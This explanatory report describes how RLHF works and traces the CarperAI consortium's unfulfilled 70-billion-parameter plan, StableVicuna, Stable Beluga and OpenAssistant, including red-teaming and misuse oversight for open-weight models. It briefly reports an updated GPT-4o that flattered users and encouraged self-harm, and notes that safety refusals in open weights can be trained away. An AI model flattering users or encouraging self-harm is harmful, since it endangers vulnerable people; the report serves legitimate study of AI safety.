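# Open RLHF-tuned language models built by consortia: who makes them, and what open release changes for safety testing and misuse oversight

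## How RLHF tuning works and what is released when a model is opened

In October 2022 CarperAI, a lab within the research collective EleutherAI, announced that it and several partners would train a large language model to follow instructions and publish it for anyone to use and build on. They would use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards answers people are likely to prefer.

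Will McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* that open sourcing "is a very effective way to expand the audience of testers". He also said such projects need oversight and administration to keep bad actors from misusing the models.

The testers in the first claim seem to be mostly people who judge the quality of a model's replies, since the remark came in a discussion of how much staff time tuning takes. Safety testing is narrower, and much of it is red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for harmful or faulty behaviour in a model, for instance by searching for inputs that get it to help with a crime. The second claim is about misuse oversight, which is the ability to notice harmful use of a model and act against it. The sections below test both claims, treating the first as a claim about safety.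 Testing them requires some knowledge of what RLHF does to a model and what a developer releases.

### The three stages of RLHF

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model tuned to follow instructions, answered in two sentences and stopped. Post-training is all the later training that makes a base model follow instructions and refuse some requests.

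Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summarization. The general-purpose version comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to the base model GPT-3 and called the results InstructGPT. The 2022 plan was explicitly modeled on InstructGPT. Habib, the chief executive of one partner, announced it under the title *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*.

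For **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 on these answers in the usual way, by having it predict the next piece of text. The resulting SFT model already replies in roughly the right form.

**The reward model.** Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These pairs are the preference data. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a smaller language model altered so that its output is a single number, the score of an answer. The training assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

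P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, a is the answer that the rater preferred, b is the answer that the rater rejected, and r(x, a) and r(x, b) are the reward model's scores for them. The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is the constant 2.718. The loss for one pair, which measures how badly the reward model predicted the rater's choice, is

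loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

with log the natural logarithm. Training changes the reward model's parameters so as to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible.

If the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the gap is 1.0. σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the reward model gave the rater's choice a 73% chance, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Had the rater chosen the other answer, the predicted chance would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would have adjusted the scores much more strongly. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same results, because only the gap enters the formula. Since a score has no meaning on its own, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

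The score predicts the preferences of a particular group of people. OpenAI's contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When the researchers split them into five groups and trained reward models on data from four, the models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same employer's instructions.

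**Reinforcement learning.** In the last stage nobody rates anything. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise, on average over many prompts and answers, is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

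where y is the answer that the model has just written to prompt x, r(x, y) is its score, and R(x, y) is the reward that remains after a penalty. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model gives to it, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The further the model drifts from its starting point, the more it pays. (InstructGPT's full objective has one more term, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary web text well. Without it the model got worse at several standard language tests.)

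To continue the example, suppose the answer that scores 2.0 is 40 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of one. If the model now makes each token twice as likely as the SFT model did, the logarithm is 40 × 0.693, or 27.7. OpenAI set β at 0.02, which gives a penalty of 0.55 and a reward of 1.45, better than an answer that scores 1.0 with no drift. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be 2.8 and the reward −0.8, which is worse than the answer with no drift.

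The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgement. The reward model was trained on answers written by earlier versions of the language model, and the penalty keeps new answers similar to those, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. When answers differ too much from the training examples, the reward model can give high scores to text that no rater would like.

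Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, tuned with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The effect of RLHF on safety is less clear. CarperAI wrote in its announcement that RLHF "dramatically reduces" risks such as misinformation and social bias, but OpenAI's own results were more mixed. On one benchmark, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language, and it showed no improvement on bias. OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and the models mostly followed harmful instructions too. When the prompt asked for maximal bias, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

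RLHF makes a model safer only as far as the raters reward safe answers. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the same procedure can train a model to refuse. But the refusals then depend on the same parameters as everything else the model does, so anyone who can change those parameters can also change what the model refuses.

### What each stage consumes

A consortium that wants to repeat the procedure has to find computing power, written demonstrations and rankings. For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues give these amounts:

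| Stage | Human input | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (GPT-3) | None beyond existing text | 3,640 petaflop/s-days |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations, from a set of about 13,000 prompts | 4.9 petaflop/s-days |
| Reward model | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers, for about 33,000 prompts | Training of one 6-billion-parameter model |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts, no ratings | 60 petaflop/s-days |

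A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day by a machine running a million billion calculations a second. The two tuning runs with reported compute figures add less than 2% to the compute used to train the base model. A group that starts from another group's open base model therefore avoids nearly all of the computation, at least for tuning of this size.

The human side is harder to skip. In the period after ChatGPT appeared, according to Lambert, open groups could not afford data budgets on the order of $100,000 to $1 million, and many doubted that they needed RLHF at all. The table also hides an input that is easy to overlook. All 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage came from people who were using OpenAI's models through its website. A new consortium has no users, and has to write its prompts or get them from volunteers. (OpenAI had the same problem at the very start,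 and asked its contractors to invent some.)

Since 2022, the recipe has expanded to let developers replace some human ratings with a model's ratings. Post-training now combines RLHF with SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning run for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, used about 5% as much computing as training its base model, and reinforcement learning's share is rising.

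### Served, open-weight and open-source models

At the end of an RLHF project, the developer has the parameters of the base model and the tuned model, the reward model, the demonstrations, the preference data, the instructions to raters and the training code. A release can include any combination of these. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) surveyed early open projects that resembled ChatGPT and concluded that openness comes in degrees.

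The three main degrees of openness are hosted access, open weights and open source. A developer that offers only hosted access keeps the model's parameters, or weights, and lets people send it text through a website or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. An open-source model also comes with its code and either its training data or a detailed account of the data, under open licences. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people still disagree about exactly which parts an open-source release must include. Most of the leading models that people call open source are only open-weight.

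Fuller releases make up a smaller share of downloads than they once did. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The fall must partly reflect a change in what people download, since the early favourites were small models for classifying and searching text, not chatbots. The pattern looks similar among general-purpose language models. In a selected sample of 41 base-model releases, *What Carries Forward?* (2026) classifies 27 as having open weights and 14 as releases that outsiders could come close to reproducing.

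An outside tester of a served model can send inputs and study the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. The tester can run standard test sets, hand-written attacks and some automated ones, but cannot separate the model from the filters around it. A blocked request may therefore show that the model is safe or only that a filter caught the wording.

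The developer can see every request, limit uses, cut off abusers, cap the volume of text and replace the model overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with open release. The case also shows that outsiders can find a serious fault with only black-box access, and that a single correction can then reach every user. Governments can also use the developer's control over access. In mid-2026 a US export-control directive led to temporary restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Shivam reported in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*.

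Testers of an open-weight model have white-box access, meaning access to its parameters and inner workings, and need no one's permission to test it. They can attack the model using its own gradients (which measure how small changes in the input alter the output), study the internal processes behind an answer, and train the model further to check for hidden dangerous abilities. They can also remove the filters, work with the tools a real attacker would use, and keep the same version for years.

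A developer can allow white-box testing without publishing a model's parameters, either by admitting chosen auditors to a secure room or by letting them run tests on parameters they cannot copy. Casper and colleagues describe ways to do both in their 2024 paper on audits. Publication lets more people examine the model, and lets them do so independently of the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this broader pool of evaluators among the main benefits of openness, though Z.AI, which co-wrote it, publishes open models itself. The framework also notes that attackers need substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain the largest models. The same must be true of volunteer testers.

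Once a model's weights are released, the developer loses most of its control over the model. It cannot see who uses the model or for what, and users can switch off any filter that comes with it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the correction helps only those who choose to install it. It can also stop offering the download, and a hosting site can delete its copy. These steps make the model harder to find but do not remove the copies people already have. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the way it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

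An open-source model comes with code, data and documentation, which let a tester look for the causes of faults as well as the faults themselves. For example, InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had instructed contractors to reward humility. An outsider with only the weights could have measured the hedging but would have had to guess the reason. With the training data, a tester can also check whether it contains a benchmark's questions, in which case a good score proves little.

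The extra disclosure changes misuse oversight much less, because anyone with the weights can already run the model unseen and retrain it. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers expected harmful uses of an open-sourced model to be hard to limit without regulation, but granted that a monitored API would reduce transparency and concentrate power in its provider. If a consortium publishes its weights, the administration that McKeon-White asked for has to happen mostly before release, through the choice of data and safeguards, or afterwards, through licences, hosting sites and courts.

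## The CarperAI consortium of 2022: what was promised and what was delivered

CarperAI had six partners in the project. EleutherAI, whose members were mostly volunteers, would train the model with Multi, a startup working on office automation. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Humanloop, which sold software for adapting language models to feedback, would collect the human judgements. CarperAI wrote that Hugging Face would host the finished model and help build demonstrations and evaluation tools. Stability AI, the startup behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, would supply the supercomputer. According to TechTarget, Stability AI disclosed a $101 million funding round in the same week.

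The partners disagreed about who owned CarperAI and who would train the model. CarperAI called itself the newest lab within EleutherAI and said EleutherAI and Multi would do the training. Habib, writing for Humanloop, called CarperAI a subsidiary of Stability AI, expected it to train the model, and mentioned neither EleutherAI nor Multi. The workshop paper *EleutherAI* (2022) supports CarperAI's account of its ownership.

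CarperAI's founder, Louis Castricato, later gave an account that could explain both versions. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, he recalled that he and a colleague had copied an existing RLHF library to make it work on larger machines. They ended up rewriting it for EleutherAI's computing cluster, founded CarperAI around it, and joined Stability AI soon afterwards. Still, a reader of both announcements in October 2022 could not have told which organisation would be responsible for the finished model.

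### A 70-billion-parameter model from scratch

Habib also gave the specifications. The model would have 70 billion parameters, and the partners would train it from scratch on a "chinchilla-optimal" dataset.

Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind published in 2022. A developer with a fixed amount of computing can spend it on a larger model or on more training text, and DeepMind's experiments showed that most developers had made their models too large and trained them on too little text. The computation needed for training is roughly

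C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. DeepMind found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens for each parameter. OpenAI had given GPT-3 fewer than two.

Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, or 6,800 petaflop/s-days, nearly twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Tuning with human feedback on InstructGPT's scale needs only a tiny fraction of that, so almost all of the computing in the consortium's plan would have gone into training the base model.

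### The safety argument

The partners based their case for the model's safety on the claim that RLHF "dramatically reduces" risks such as misinformation and social bias. They called RLHF an essential step towards safe public use, but had no measurements of their own because they had not yet built the model. They cited people's preference for InstructGPT over much larger untuned models, which is mainly evidence about usefulness.

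Ordinary users may run into misinformation and bias by accident. InstructGPT's tuning had not solved the separate problem of people who want help with a crime. CarperAI acknowledged that base models "can be used in harmful applications", but offered only tuning as a remedy.

The announcement contains no plan for red-teaming before release. The partners did not name any testers, or any result that would make them hold the model back. Hugging Face's evaluation tools came closest to a testing role, but CarperAI did not specify what they would measure. The partners also set no conditions for using the released model, gave no way to report faults and named no one to handle reports of misuse. They may have intended to settle these matters later, since the model was at least months away.

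### The training library

The consortium's most complete product was trlX, a software library for RLHF. CarperAI released it a week before the consortium announced its plans, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it.

The library reduces the memory needed for reinforcement learning, which requires holding the model in training, a frozen copy for measuring its drift, and a reward model of similar size. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, described a way for the model and its frozen copy to share some layers. In tests on a simple task with models of up to 20 billion parameters, they could freeze about half the layers without lowering the best reward. For the larger models, freezing nearly all the layers saved close to half the memory.

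Havrilla and colleagues then repeated two published RLHF experiments, one on summarizing Reddit posts and one on a general assistant, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. In the assistant experiment, raters preferred the RLHF-tuned models to SFT models of the same size at least 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the software works, but not that the resulting models refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained only on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data. They also told raters that if a user asked for something harmful, they should ignore the harm when choosing the more helpful answer and score harmfulness separately. Their paper is more cautious than the 2022 announcement, and in it they warn that models remain prone to hallucination and bias after RLHF.

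### StableVicuna and its data

In April 2023 Stability AI presented StableVicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. None of the partners had trained its base model. Duy Phung of CarperAI started from Vicuna, another group's instruction-tuned version of Meta's base model, LLaMA.

The recipe followed InstructGPT's three stages. For supervised fine-tuning, CarperAI combined 161,443 messages from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, with 437,605 prompt-answer pairs from the GPT4All dataset and 52,000 from the Alpaca dataset. OpenAI's models had generated the text in the last two datasets, which make up about 75% of the items. This percentage is rough because it counts a single message and a prompt-answer pair as one item each. CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B*, the model card that accompanied the download, also gives slightly different details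 for GPT4All. CarperAI had complained in October that OpenAI kept its instruction-following models behind an API, but six months later it was using the output of such models as training data.

Next, CarperAI trained a reward model on preference data from three sources:

| Preference data | Whose preferences | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 7,213 | 1.4% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness set | Workers hired by Anthropic | 160,800 | 31.1% |
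| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users, through their votes | 348,718 | 67.5% |
| Total | | 516,731 | 100% |

Scale AI and Humanloop supplied none of the data. CarperAI's model card lists 385,000 comparisons in the Stanford set, which would raise that set's share to about 70%. The smaller number probably leaves out examples that the Stanford researchers had reserved for testing.

Most of the "human feedback" therefore came from Reddit users who did not know they were providing it. The Stanford researchers paired comments on the same Reddit post, in subjects from cooking to legal advice. If the newer comment had a higher score than the older one, they recorded the newer one as the preferred answer, because it had won more approval in less time. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, Reddit voters had no instructions on what to reward, and may have voted for a comment because it was funny or because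 they agreed with it.

Harmlessness comparisons were a small part of the mixture. Nathan Lambert, who conducted the Interconnects interview, estimated that they made up roughly a quarter of Anthropic's set. That would be about 40,000 comparisons, or 8% of the total, though their influence on the reward model may not have matched their share.

Castricato said in the same interview that many newcomers to RLHF add a dataset because it is supposed to be about safety, without looking closely at it, and hope for good behaviour. To trace the effects of preference data himself, he had trained several models on the same dataset, removing a different random tenth each time, and compared how they behaved. The models differed, but he found the differences extremely hard to measure and had almost no way to tell which missing examples had caused them. If that is typical, a tester who downloads a model's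 preference data may still be unable to explain a particular fault.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with PPO. CarperAI set the drift penalty, β, to 0.1 at the start, and the software adjusted it during training to keep drift near a chosen target.

In the model card, CarperAI acknowledged that it had not studied how the tuning affected the model's behaviour or toxicity, and warned users not to take the model's answers as a source of truth. Stability AI published benchmark scores and a public demonstration, and asked users for feedback.

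### Why StableVicuna was not open source

Stability AI's headline called StableVicuna open source, but CarperAI published only the difference between each StableVicuna parameter and its counterpart in Meta's LLaMA. If a parameter was 0.52 in LLaMA and 0.49 in StableVicuna, the file held −0.03. To get a working model, users had to apply to Meta for LLaMA and then run a script that added the two sets of numbers together. This let CarperAI share its own work without distributing Meta's model, which Meta had licensed for non-commercial use. CarperAI's licence for the difference file also ruled out commercial use.

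*StableVicuna*, from the European Open Source AI Index, lists other gaps. Meta had not disclosed LLaMA's training data, so an outside tester could examine the tuning data but not the text used to train the base model. CarperAI released the script for adding the files but not the code used to train this model, although trlX and the main training settings were public.

Meta's application process was the only real control on who could use LLaMA, and it was weak because, according to the index, a leaked copy was in wide circulation. People willing to ignore the licence could skip the application, so the process probably held back careful researchers more than anyone planning misuse.

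### Whether the 70-billion-parameter model ever appeared

A model of the promised size did come out under CarperAI's name in July 2023. Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023) introduced two large models from "Stability AI and its CarperAI lab", and the second had 70 billion parameters. It matched the original plan in little else:

| | Planned model, October 2022 | StableVicuna, April 2023 | Stable Beluga 2, July 2023 |
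|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| Base model | New | Meta's LLaMA | Meta's Llama 2 |
| Tuning | RLHF | SFT and RLHF | SFT |
| Main tuning data | New human feedback | Existing human and machine-made data | 600,000 machine-made examples |
| Commercial use | Not specified | No | No |
| Safety testing | None announced | No study of behaviour or toxicity | Internal red-teaming |

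Stability AI said it had red-teamed Stable Beluga to keep the model "polite and harmless", and it invited outsiders to do more. The announcement did not include the methods or results, so an outside tester would not have known what the company had already tried.

The consortium almost certainly never released the model it promised. In March 2023 EleutherAI still described a 20-billion-parameter model from early 2022 as its largest. A month later Stability AI called the much smaller StableVicuna the first of its kind, which it could hardly have done if the 70-billion-parameter model had been available. CarperAI's Hugging Face page lists 14 models. The promised model is not among the ten most recently updated, and the other four have not changed since 2022, when there would barely have been time to train a model of this size.

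The only visible trace of work on the planned model is a small project named "instructgpt" on the code-sharing site GitHub. CarperAI created it nine days before the announcement and last changed it on 8 November 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The project contains less than six kilobytes of files and a list of research questions about "BigModelName", apparently a placeholder for the planned model. One of the questions is how important it is to train on human-written answers before reinforcement learning, so some basic choices about training were still open when the partners announced the model.

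### Why the plan changed

The record contains no explanation for the change. Stability AI did not mention the plan when it announced StableVicuna or Stable Beluga, and EleutherAI left it out of its March 2023 review of the previous year and a half. Castricato did not mention it either when he talked about the founding of CarperAI and his departure. Several developments in the months after the announcement could explain the change.

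The most likely explanation is that the base model was no longer worth the expense. In early 2023 Meta made LLaMA available to researchers in sizes of up to 65 billion parameters, and had trained the largest version on about as much text as the consortium had planned to use. EleutherAI wrote in March that it had trained its own large models because researchers lacked access to such systems, and that it could now turn to studying them because many more groups wanted to train and release them. EleutherAI was describing its general direction, but the same reasoning applies to a 70-billion-parameter model that would have duplicated LLaMA at great cost.

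By April 2023, Stability AI, the owner of the supercomputer, was building its own base models and looking elsewhere for human feedback. That month it released the first StableLM language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and promised versions of 15 to 65 billion, as Silicon Republic's *Stability AI launches language model to take on ChatGPT* (2023) reported. It announced a crowd-sourced RLHF programme at the same time.

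CarperAI also had technical difficulties. Havrilla and colleagues presented trlX as suitable for models of 70 billion parameters and more, but the largest models in their human evaluations had 20 billion. Castricato said that CarperAI typically used about 100 graphics processors to run PPO at 70 to 100 billion parameters. Its software used separate systems for writing answers and for updating the model, so it had to keep copying the updated parameters from one to the other. Castricato did not think the team ever found an effective way to do this copying. These difficulties may have slowed tuning, but they do not explain why there was no base model to tune.

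ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 made RLHF famous and brought trlX sudden attention. Castricato recalled that CarperAI had designed the library for companies with a thousand processors, but that many of the new users were hobbyists who wanted help with tiny models. The GitHub project had already gone quiet three weeks before ChatGPT's release, however, so ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation.

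### What became of the partners

CarperAI gradually separated from EleutherAI, and its activity then declined. By March 2023 EleutherAI listed it among the groups whose founders had left to start their own organisations. Castricato became head of language models at Stability AI, left in the summer of 2023 and returned to EleutherAI, which *trlX* (Castricato, 2023) gave as his affiliation that December. He then started Synth Labs, a model alignment company. The last change to trlX was made on 8 January 2024, according to Good First Issue's *Repository Issues*, so anyone who still uses the library has to maintain it themselves.

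EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023, funded by donations and grants, and now has 15 full- and part-time staff. Part of its work is on safeguards that remain effective when someone trains an open-weight model further, a problem the 2022 announcement did not mention.

In August 2025 Humanloop (2025) announced that it was joining Anthropic, which does not publish its leading models, and would close its platform on 8 September. Bowden (2025) reports in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* that Anthropic hired the three founders, including Habib, and several engineers and researchers, but did not acquire the company's assets or intellectual property.

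The project's own records show how far the other partners kept to their original roles. Hugging Face did what it had promised. Two of its staff helped with the StableVicuna demonstration, and its site still hosts CarperAI's files. Stability AI supported and published StableVicuna. Scale AI and Multi do not appear in the model's acknowledgements, and CarperAI's seven public datasets include no new human feedback from Scale AI or Humanloop.

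### The limits of a single case

The CarperAI project shows that a consortium can announce a model and fail to produce it, even with six partners, a supercomputer and a working training library. The partners also described the model's safety before there was anything to test. But one case cannot show how often such projects fail. It also cannot separate the effects of LLaMA, Stability AI's change of direction and the engineering problems, because all three came within a few months of one another.

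The CarperAI case is even weaker evidence on whether open release brings more safety testing, because outsiders never had the promised model to test. StableVicuna is a poor substitute because, although people were still downloading its difference file about 900 times a month long after work on trlX had stopped, we can't tell how many of them were looking for faults.

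## OpenAssistant: volunteers as the human raters

OpenAssistant got its human feedback from volunteers, whereas the CarperAI consortium had planned to get it through companies. LAION, a German non-profit association whose image datasets were used to train Stable Diffusion, ran a website where anyone could write, label and rank messages for an open alternative to ChatGPT. The oldest message in the final dataset dates from 16 January 2023, and the project closed that October.

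Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber and OpenAssistant's public face, said in Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 733* (2023) that open groups lacked good base models and suitable datasets when ChatGPT came out. He thought the lack of datasets was the bigger problem. The team took its plan from the InstructGPT paper and began by collecting human data. It also wanted a model that could run on a single high-end consumer graphics processor, according to LAION's documentation.

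### How a conversation grew

OpenAssistant stored its conversations as trees. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others wrote competing replies as the assistant, and someone else then answered one of those replies as the user. Each reply could start its own branch.

The team divided the work into five types of task, so that a volunteer who did one and never came back had still contributed something useful:

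| Task | What the volunteer did | One of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Write a prompt | Started a new conversation | Ask about real-life situations and needs |
| Reply as the user | Continued a conversation | Don't change the subject without saying so |
| Reply as the assistant | Answered the user | Give only facts that credible sources support |
| Label a message | Marked problems such as spam and hate speech, and scored quality | Judge by the guidelines, not by personal beliefs |
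| Rank replies | Put replies to the same message in order | Place "I don't know" below a correct answer and above a wrong one |

The project's paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, reports that a tree had a target size of nine messages, with at most two replies to any message. A new prompt first went to three reviewers. The threshold for accepting it was 0.6, so two of the three had to approve if each gave a simple yes or no.

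An accepted prompt then entered a lottery, because the website limited how many trees could grow at once. After the lottery picked a prompt, volunteers added replies, and three people reviewed each one. When the tree was big enough, at least three volunteers ranked the competing replies. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* lists the state of every tree in November 2023:

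| State | Trees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt under review | 4,319 | 6.1% |
| Prompt waiting in the lottery | 44,550 | 63.1% |
| Growing | 3,102 | 4.4% |
| Replies awaiting ranking | 20 | under 0.1% |
| Complete | 13,854 | 19.6% |
| Stopped for low quality | 1,708 | 2.4% |
| Halted by moderation | 3,089 | 4.4% |
| Total | 70,642 | 100% |

Nearly two-thirds of the trees consisted of a single accepted prompt that nobody had been asked to answer. Writing a question takes a minute, but a good answer may take research, and each finished tree also needed rankings and about 27 reviews.

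This affected the smaller languages most. The final dataset has 763 messages in Swedish, but only one belongs to a complete tree. Of the 1,635 messages in Korean, 24 do. English and Spanish together account for about 69% of the messages in complete trees. Spanish probably has such a large share because Carlos Santana, whom the team thanked in its paper, had promoted the website widely to Spanish speakers.

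Volunteers often ranked the same replies differently, so the team merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. The method counts how many people preferred each reply in each pairing, accepts the clearest results first, and skips any result that would make the order circular.

Suppose seven people rank replies A, B and C. Three choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. A then beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. These results cannot all hold in one ranking, so the method drops the narrowest, C's win over A, and the merged order is A, B, C.

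With only two replies, ranked pairs is just a majority vote. Two replies also yield only one comparison, while OpenAI's longer rankings yielded many more. This may be one reason CarperAI got so few comparisons from OpenAssistant's data for StableVicuna.

### Points, moderators and the Trollboard

Volunteers earned points for their work, and leaderboards displayed the most active contributors. Moderators also had access to a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative feedback they had received and helped moderators decide whose messages to check first.

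Some moderation was automatic. The software deleted replies with more than four red flags and halted a tree if more than 25 people skipped the chance to reply. The "halted" row in the table may therefore include trees that no moderator looked at.

Volunteers could also cheat by pasting in answers from ChatGPT, the kind of text that dominated StableVicuna's fine-tuning data. OpenAssistant's guidelines forbade this, and the team banned people who did it and deleted their contributions. The team also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but admitted that these checks could not catch everything.

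### Who took part and who paid

The team published its first dataset and models on 15 April 2023 (Stanley, 2023). By then, more than 13,500 volunteers had produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, given 461,292 quality ratings and completed 10,968 conversation trees. LAION advertised "over 600k human-generated data points", which is roughly the sum of the messages and ratings, so about three-quarters of them were ratings of someone else's text.

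OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and OpenAssistant had several hundred times as many people. But a small group of heavy contributors did a large share of the work, and the team warned that these contributors' values and interests are probably overrepresented in the dataset.

In the team's survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The respondents were only about 2% of the volunteers, and the team recruited them through the chat service Discord, which favoured its most active users. The survey is therefore a weak guide to the whole group, though it gives no evidence that the group was balanced. Of the respondents, 81% strongly agreed that they were glad to have contributed, and 59% agreed that the messages they rated were of really high quality.

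The volunteers also wrote the code and handled moderation. Redmond AI provided computing power for training, while Stability AI and Hugging Face provided it for running the finished models for users. Weights & Biases supplied its experiment-tracking software. LAION provided legal advice and was the website's official contact.

These gifts were substantial. According to a draft report on Weights & Biases, the reward models alone took 9,213 hours on A100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, or more than a year of continuous work for one processor. The team found that the choice of base model affected a reward model's accuracy more than any of the training settings it tried.

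### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

OpenAssistant used CarperAI's trlX library for the reinforcement learning stage. Its most useful test compares two versions of Meta's LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, one with SFT only and one with RLHF:

| Test | What it measures | SFT | RLHF | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven standard tests | Language understanding and reasoning | 68.03 | 68.51 | not given |
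| Vicuna Elo | Quality of answers, with language models as judges | 979 | 1068 | 1110 |
| OpenAI Evals | A mixture of tasks | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | Writing programs that work | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

RLHF clearly helped only on the Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess that turns wins and losses into points. A model that leads by d points should win a share of comparisons equal to

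1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The RLHF model's lead of 89 points therefore corresponds to winning about 63% of the time. However, the judges were language models, and their ratings may differ from people's. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the RLHF model solved about eight fewer than the SFT model, a gap small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

Users told the team that the RLHF models followed instructions more closely, but the gains were less consistent than OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT. The team suspected its reward model was the cause. OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked answers written by other volunteers, because the project was already collecting those rankings for quality control, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked answers generated by OpenAI's SFT model.

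The difference matters because the reward model later has to score a language model's answers, and people and models tend to make different mistakes. A volunteer may write a short, careless answer with a typo, while a model is more likely to write several polished paragraphs around an invented fact. A reward model trained on the volunteers' answers may therefore learn to penalize carelessness but not fluent invention. The drift penalty doesn't solve this, because it keeps the model close to the SFT model, not to the volunteers who wrote the ranked answers.

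The team offered this only as a partial explanation and had not tested it. OpenAssistant also had fewer comparisons per prompt than OpenAI and a much less uniform group of raters, and either could have weakened the reward model. A proper test would have the same volunteers rank both kinds of answer, then train a separate reward model on each set of rankings. The team planned to collect rankings of its own SFT model's answers. The final dataset's format has a field for marking messages as machine-written, but no such test appears in its documentation.

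### Evidence on safety

None of the four tests in the table measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The team's safety evidence is mostly about the data. It ran Detoxify, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be offensive in various ways, on 74,781 messages and compared those that moderation had removed with those it had kept. The average scores for three of the six categories were:

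| Category | 3,422 deleted messages | 71,359 retained messages |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 1.965% | 0.574% |
| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% |

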